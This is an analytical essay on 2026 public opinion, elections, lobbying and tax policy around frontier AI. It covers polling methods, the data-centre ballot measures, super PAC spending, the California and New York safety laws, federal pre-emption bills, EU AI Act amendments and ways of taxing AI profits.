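Independent pollsters ask about AI taxes less often, and many published figures come from groups that want such taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites two examples. Project 270 published an October 2026 survey by the Democratic polling firm Impact Research and others, in which 64% of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, found that 69% of working-class voters would tax "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

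Neither sample represents the whole country. The first question also mentions technology companies that voters may dislike for reasons unrelated to AI, and the second describes a harm before proposing the remedy. Such polls can be accurate, but a campaign group can choose a question that favors its position and not publish disappointing answers.

Small changes to a question about a tax can change people's answers a good deal. In the Data for Progress poll, support depended heavily on how the government would spend the money. When Verasight let people choose from a list of taxes, fewer than half chose even the most popular one. People may support a tax when a pollster describes it to them but not choose it from a list.

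Support for safety rules stays high when pollsters mention a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% called AI guardrails important, and 86% still wanted independent standards even if they slowed development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see slower development as a drawback. A tougher test would be to ask whether people would still support the rules if they raised the price of AI services or delayed a medical treatment by two years.

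Rivalry with other countries doesn't seem to reverse the answer either. About four in five of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet the same share wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of the AI race. A cleaner test would be to ask half of a sample one question and the other half the same question with a sentence about China added.

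Party labels could do more to split the majority. In spring 2025, with Trump in the White House, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. The parties have not yet settled into opposing sides on AI policy, as the journalist Clara Ence Morse said in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. If they do, Achen and Bartels would expect many voters to adopt their party's position, and support for rules would probably fall among one party's voters.

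### What yes-or-no questions leave out

Majority support for several measures doesn't show which one the public would choose. Suppose the options are a federal licence, separate state rules, and a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and everyone prefers any of these to no new rules. A pollster who asks about each law separately would find 100% support for all three. The results would be the same whether everyone ranked the licence first or the public were split into three equal blocs whose rankings formed a majority cycle, in which each law would lose a head-to-head vote to one of the others.

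If majorities prefer each of the three laws to existing law, then existing law loses to all three and can't be part of a cycle with them. A government that does nothing therefore can't cite Condorcet in its defense, at least if people who say they support a law really do prefer it to existing law. It can only say that it doesn't know which law to pass. In a legislature, though, existing law may still survive, because supporters of each law can vote down the other two.

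A poll could detect a cycle only if respondents ranked the options. A sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could reveal a cycle with majorities near two thirds, but not one with majorities of 51%. No pollster appears to have published a national survey in which respondents ranked three or more ways of taxing or regulating frontier AI companies. Verasight's respondents chose among seven ideas without ranking them.

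Another method is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two packages whose features the researcher varies at random. One package might combine a federal regulator with a 3% levy, and the other state regulators with no levy. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature adds to a package's support. Pascal König and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study AI products, and found that consumers would pay more for AI that explains itself but not for greener AI. No one appears to have run such an experiment on packages of taxes and rules for frontier AI companies.

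If someone ran one, the usual summary of the results could mislead. Suppose 40% of people always choose the package with a levy. The other 60% would rather have no levy, but they care more about having a federal regulator, and they consider the levy only when the two packages have the same kind of regulator. Take the pairs in which one package has a levy and the other doesn't. In half of these the regulators are the same, so the 60% reject the levy. In the other half they follow the regulator, which comes with the levy half the time. They therefore choose the levy in a quarter of all these pairs, and its overall share is

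0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55.

People choose the option with the levy 55% of the time, although 60% of them don't want the levy, because its supporters care more about it than its opponents do. To measure the majority's view, the researcher would have to look only at pairs of options that are identical except for the levy.

### One vote for many issues

Even voters with clear views on AI can only choose between candidates. Suppose Party A opposes an AI levy, Party B supports it, and the parties also disagree about health care and immigration. Five voters each support the party they agree with on most issues.

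| Voter | AI | Health care | Immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B | B | B | A |

Party A wins by three votes to two, although a majority sides with Party B on every issue. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this pattern in 1976 and called it the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued in 1902 that temporary single-issue leagues should replace permanent parties. The result occurs even though no voter in the table is confused or misinformed and nobody has lobbied anyone.

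The result depends on how much weight voters give each issue. Voter 3 wants the levy but agrees with Party A on health care and immigration. If AI mattered more to her than those two issues combined, she would switch and Party B would win. Party A can therefore safely oppose a popular levy as long as few voters in her position choose a party based on it.

### How much AI weighed in the 2026 midterms

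Estimates of how many Americans treated AI as a voting issue in November 2026 depend on the question asked. According to EconoTimes, an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction extremely important. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined two subjects, and voters could call any number of issues a major factor.

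Few voters name AI as the most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters, of whom about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That leaves at most about three in ten for AI, health care, immigration, the war with Iran and all other issues combined.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of bundling. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, and most voted for Republican candidates anyway. These voters resemble voter 3 in the table, though some may have had a Republican candidate who also opposed data centres.

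Democrats won control of Congress, and most voters who opposed data centres backed them. An exit poll by Hart Research, publicised by the campaign group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump. So Democrats might have won just as easily if AI had not come up in the campaign.

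Individual races are also hard to interpret. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres, but Stanciuc notes that Abbott had himself told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits in September. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, whether the money came from opponents or supporters of stronger regulation. These losses look more like a swing against Republicans than a judgement on AI policy.

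### The votes on data centres

Local ballot measures avoid the bundling problem, because voters answer one question at a time. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against data centres in 40. News outlets' counts differ slightly, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives 45 measures. About a dozen places had not reported any votes when Whalen (2026) described the results on election night in *Voters across the country reject data centers*.

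The 40 defeats came on different questions. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters in Illinois backed moratoriums or answered non-binding questions. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, decided against allowing data centres in one valley. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

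Adding such results together requires deciding which answer counts as opposition. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorted every yes and no into "restrict" or "allow", so a vote against letting a council approve data centres counted as a vote to restrict them. This is sensible, but it treats a permanent ban and an advisory measure as the same result.

The places that voted were not typical either. Many had a proposed data centre nearby, and the campaign Conserve Ohio helped people in many Ohio communities draft their measures. But national polls also found majority opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and Quinnipiac found 72% opposed and 21% in favour.

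Opposition to data centres may be fairly new. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, about twice the share that supported one in Quinnipiac's poll a year later. Some of the difference may come from wording, but PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over that year. A government that assumed the 2025 figure would hold would have misjudged voters in 2026.

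People gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centres, such as electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. When Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June 2026 with 88% of the vote, the measure's stated aims included protecting air, drinking water and public health, as Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports. Such a ban could win votes both from people who fear that AI will escape human control and from people who use a chatbot every day but want data centres built elsewhere.

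These votes also can't show whether the country wants fewer data centres. Each town chose between having one and having it built elsewhere. If every town refused, there would be nowhere to build, but no town voted on that outcome.

Opposition to a data centre also doesn't imply support for taxing AI companies or licensing their models. A town that bans data centres gives up the property tax they would have paid, so a resident who mainly wants a share of the industry's money has a reason to vote against a ban. Still, in Quinnipiac's poll 86% supported safety standards and 72% opposed a local data centre, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 58% must have held both views. That doesn't mean they would give up one policy to get the other.

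The nearest thing to a direct vote on taxation came in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Wisconsin cities can set up special districts in which the growth in property tax revenue pays for development, a common way to subsidise large projects. Residents voted 66% to 34% to require the city to get voters' approval before creating any such district worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Opponents of tax incentives for a data centre in Independence, Missouri, petitioned for a referendum too. The city said its charter didn't allow a vote on that subject, and in March a judge agreed.

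## Whether industry money decides AI law

A town can keep out a data centre, but only a state or national legislature can make an AI company test its models. American legislators have been trying to do this since 2024, against companies that can pay for lobbyists, advertisements and election campaigns. The companies have stopped some bills and weakened others, but they have also lost fights despite spending heavily.

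### California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and limited lawsuits over harm that hadn't happened yet. Anthropic then tentatively supported the amended bill (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

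Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by about three to one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He wrote that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. AI companies had opposed the bill, but so had some university researchers, so we can't tell from the veto alone whether Newsom gave in to the industry or agreed with it.

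Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Before the final vote, Wiener removed a requirement for outside audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion.

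New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, by large majorities in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the text close to California's law, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

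In both states the legislature passed a strong bill, and the governor then stopped or weakened it. A company that has lost in the legislature can still block or weaken a bill by persuading the governor alone.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Companies that operate nationwide would rather persuade Congress than fifty state legislatures. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported this moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

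The margin overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he was sure to lose. Republicans were circulating new language by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a state that ignored the threat kept its law unless a judge struck it down.

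In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal duties for frontier AI developers in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws about how companies develop models. States could still have regulated how people use them. The draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The maximum fine was $1 million a day. A company with $10 billion in revenue that broke the rules for a whole year could have owed 3.65% of that revenue, far more than the fine for a single violation in California.

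Federal law can set a floor that states may build on, or a ceiling that stops them from demanding more. Brad Carson, who heads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the states' current rules into a ceiling, and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also rejected pre-emption. The draft met resistance both from people who wanted more regulation and from people who wanted less. The imaginary legislature choosing among federal rules, state rules and no rules could get stuck in the same way.

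The three-year limit was a real concession to the states, because supporters of the pre-emption would have had to win another vote to extend it. But AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that noticed a new danger in the first year could not have acted on it until the pre-emption expired.

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and then introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, it overrides less state law than the draft, requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits, and creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable. The bill's duties depend on how much a company invests in AI research and development,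 according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Unlike a revenue threshold, that could cover a company that spends billions on a model before it has anything to sell.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a separate safety bill, but their talks had reached a standstill by late September (Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but Congress went home to campaign without passing any.

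On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. Anthropic was the frontier company most willing to accept regulation, yet its draft left most decisions about releasing a model to the companies.

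### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

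Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, gets much of its support from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. That condition may make little difference, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns.

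AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $250 million total in White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which wanted different laws and spent mostly on different races. For example, crypto companies spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so his victory is not evidence about the power of AI companies.

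The most expensive AI contest was the June primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote with the help of $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

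Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. Calvin is not a neutral source, because his group campaigns for AI safety laws. But if he was right, $8 million of attack ads helped Bores come within a few thousand votes of winning.

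After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table lists the AI money in the competitive races that White described the morning after the November vote. It includes money spent in those candidates' primaries but excludes the crypto money spent on some of the races.

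| Race | AI money | Spender | Side won in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Leading the Future | No |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel | You Can Push Back | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Public First | No |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
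| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Public First | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Leading the Future | No |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Public First | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
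| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Alliance for a Better Future | No |

About $7.6 million of this money was on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. The total is only about an eighth of what AI super PACs spent, and four other close races were still undecided when White wrote. Counts also differ, and Stan, for example, gives $4.8 million for South Carolina. All the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, so the national swing explains these results at least as well as the money does.

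### Why success rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would have won anyway. If it supports 90 certain winners and 10 candidates in close races, and all 10 lose, it can still advertise a 90% success rate.

Crypto's largest super PAC, Fairshake, claimed to have picked the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money backed losers. Leading the Future seems to have followed a similar strategy in the autumn, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

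Money for a safe candidate may still reward her for past votes in Congress or make her more willing to take a meeting. Any such effect would show up in her later conduct, not in the election result.

An attack on one candidate can also frighten others. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Suppose 50 state legislators are each considering an AI safety bill, and a $10 million campaign against one of them persuades 10 others not to introduce theirs. Spending records would show the one expensive race but not the 10 missing bills. If the threat alone deterred every legislator, the super PAC wouldn't have to spend anything. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election.

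Some politicians weren't deterred. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI money and won his state Senate race in June, and Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". But examples like this leave out politicians who were frightened off. A better test would follow many legislators over time and compare those in close seats, who have most to fear from a super PAC, with those in safe ones. Even then, growing public interest in AI might hide the money's effect by encouraging new bills faster than the money discouraged them.

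### Congress after the election

Several Democrats proposed AI plans soon after their party won control of Congress. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, promised to advance bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for harm (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Other Senate Democrats were debating how to write rules quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). In early December, two House Democrats and a Republican were setting up an AI safety caucus, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

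None of this was law by 5 December. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, doubts that members who take the industry's money will regulate it. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Amodei expects "an intense time for AI legislation" and says he will campaign for strong rules. Both could be right if Congress passes a law that the companies helped to write.

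Delay helps some companies more than others. Rogelberg suggests that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future. But delay also leaves California's and New York's laws in force, and one of the network's main aims is to get rid of such laws. It also gives other states time to pass their own. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill by June, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Studies of industry influence

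Election spending is public, but much lobbying happens in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts who could see some of it for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

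The interviewers gave interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information officials receive in nine. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Few seemed to share Stigler's concern that established firms would seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

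Most of the experts interviewed also thought that the industry had not captured US policy as of early 2024, before the SB 1047 fight and the super PACs. Capture is hard to establish because AI regulation has many goals. The experts named 14, and an official who relaxes a rule to encourage innovation serves one of them but may set back another.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and playing the victim, and count instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least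 one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on 249 instances.

The number depends heavily on which articles the annotators read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters stories. That gap surely reflects how the articles were chosen, since the researchers had collected articles about regulation and influence, while Reuters was covering the news. The two annotators' low initial agreement also suggests that other readers might have reached a different total, although discussion let the two correct simple oversights.

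Even a perfect count could not show that influence worked, because an article about a company that lobbied for a moratorium and lost 99 to 1 would add as many instances as an article about one that lobbied and won. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether the mechanisms cause regulatory outcomes. To find that out, a researcher would need to compare similar bills that faced more and less lobbying, or trace a particular change in a bill to the company that asked for it. The study's list could suggest where to look for such changes.

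### The European Union

Companies also influence laws in the EU, which has nothing like a super PAC. In late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral, a French developer of such models, had lobbied for lighter treatment, and Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, was a shareholder in the company and an adviser to it. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues also mentioned attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computation threshold.

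The final Act imposed binding duties on general-purpose models against the three governments' wishes, though open-source developers won a partial exemption. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues complain that successive drafts of a code of practice under the Act grew weaker, until human rights protections became optional.

In 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies wanted the delay, but the technical standards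 that would tell them how to comply were also late. The delay applied to high-risk uses and left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, so frontier companies gained less than the headlines suggested.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators added it after an outcry over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children. The amendment therefore gave companies a delay on a technical subject but banned products that had made people furious. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet and noisy politics, although the ban also put little burden on most companies, which did not want to sell such apps.

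### Control, division or public pressure

The Senate abandoned the moratorium, and California and New York have frontier laws, so industry does not simply control AI law. But the veto of SB 1047, the amendments to the RAISE Act and the long inaction in Congress are what one would expect if companies could usually stop or soften the rules that would burden them most. Each outcome could have another explanation, such as a governor's sincere doubts or a dispute over pre-emption, but it is harder to explain all the softening that way, because the changes went mostly in the direction the companies wanted.

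Divisions within the industry help explain why any law passed. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it difficult for other companies to say that nobody could comply. But the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly held them to commitments they had already made. Anthropic's leaked bill suggests that its disagreement with OpenAI's backers is also limited, since both sides would override at least some state laws.

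Public pressure best explains the nudification ban and the rush of plans after the midterms. It probably also contributed to the defeat of the moratorium, though governors and attorneys general had their own reason to defend the states' powers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed its pre-emption after consumer and safety groups complained, which is evidence that organised groups outside the industry can change a bill's details as well as its chances of passing.

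On this record, public attention has had more influence over whether legislators act, and companies have had more influence over what the laws require. Election money is the most visible part of the companies' influence, but there is the least evidence that it works. Their expertise and their access to governors and congressional staff probably matter more. No American legislature has overridden the objections of both Anthropic and OpenAI to enact a law that requires independent audits and lets officials block a dangerous model. If Congress did so, that would be strong evidence that public pressure can also decide what laws require.

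## Whether taxes can reach the profits from AI

Congress hasn't passed a special tax on AI companies, so it relies on the ordinary corporate income tax to reach their profits. That tax collects nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because, as Ramzanali explains, they aren't profitable.

Anthropic may soon be profitable. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

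Even then, the first profits would bring in little tax. US law lets a company use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. A company with $20 billion of past losses and a $5 billion profit would pay the 21% tax on only $1 billion. Its bill would be $210 million, or 4.2% of its profit.

Much of what customers pay for AI also ends up with other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

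The cloud companies are very profitable but pay far less than 21% in tax. The table combines figures from *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), by the left-leaning think tank ITEP, with ITEP tax rates that Ramzanali cites.

| Company | Federal tax breaks in 2025 | Effective federal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $18.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Meta | $13.7 billion | 3.6% |
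| Microsoft | $18.7 billion | 2.4% |
| Amazon | $17.4 billion | 1.4% |

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received another $6.8 billion. Amazon's federal income tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts find profitable corporations paid little or no federal income tax*.

One large tax break is accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out. In 2025 Congress restored the right to deduct the whole cost at once. Suppose a cloud company makes $10 billion a year before equipment costs and spends $10 billion in the first year on servers that last five years.

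| | Tax in year 1 | Tax in each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts $2 billion a year | $1.68 billion | $1.68 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Deducts $10 billion at once | $0 | $2.1 billion | $8.4 billion |

The company pays the same total tax, but later. At an interest rate of 5%, the delay is worth about $190 million, much less than the $1.68 billion the company saves in the first year. Figures for a single year's tax breaks therefore exaggerate the lasting gain from this rule. But a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing the tax, and the cloud companies have been doing that.

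Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that borrowing can turn the postponement into a subsidy. Suppose a profitable company wants a $100 machine that will bring in $107 a year later and then be worthless. If there were no taxes and it borrowed the $100 at 8%, it would lose $1. With a 21% tax and an immediate deduction, it saves $21 in tax at once and borrows only $79. A year later, it keeps $84.53 of the $107 after tax. Repaying the loan costs $83.99 after deducting the interest, so the company gains 54 cents instead of losing $1.

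### The taxes that AI could erode

About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly income tax on wages and payroll taxes. Suppose an employer pays a worker $100,000 and the government collects $28,000 of it. The employer replaces her with an AI service that costs $40,000, so its profit rises by $60,000 and it pays $12,600 more in tax. If the AI company has no taxable profit, the government loses $15,400. It may get some of this back if she finds another job or if shareholders pay tax on the extra profit.

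Korinek and Lockwood, two American economists, calculate the most that a tax on labour can raise. Let α be the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and let ε measure how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. A tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of the economy's output, but output shrinks as people work less. In their model, the tax that raises the most money brings in

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

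as a share of output. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the limit is about 46% of output. If capital receives 90%, it is under 10%.

But labour's share would have to fall very fast to reduce revenue soon. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* presents an estimate that the share would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell below the previous year's level. ITIF is a think tank that gets some of its money from technology companies.

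Economic growth can offset the revenue lost when income shifts from labour to capital. Suppose taxes take 30% of labour income and 10% of capital income. When labour's share falls from 57% to 52%, revenue falls from 21.4% to 20.4% of the economy. If the economy also grows by 5%, the government collects about as many dollars as before. ITIF calculates that labour's share would therefore have to fall to about 21% for revenue to keep weakening over a decade, which it considers too extreme to plan for.

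Total revenue is only part of the problem, because higher unemployment also increases what a government has to pay for. Korinek and Lockwood study the case where AI does nearly all valuable work, and anyone who expects that would not find 21% extreme. ITIF has a good argument against rushing into a new tax, but it doesn't show that the present tax system would be adequate in that case.

### Taxing what people spend

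Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, so Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. Under a 25% tax on everything people buy, $125 buys $100 worth of goods, so the tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Owners of AI companies would therefore pay it when they spend their money, even if they have never earned a wage.

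Like Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on the income that owners don't invest, a consumption tax doesn't discourage investment as long as the rate stays the same, but a tax on computing power does. Suppose investors will pay for a data centre if it returns at least 8% a year, and competition keeps the return at 8%. A tax that takes two points of that return stops the project. If control of a leading model raises the return to 30%, the extra 22 points are economic rent, and investors will still build if the government takes half of them. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax rent heavily, whether it comes from monopoly profits or from assets that nobody can copy, such as some datasets.

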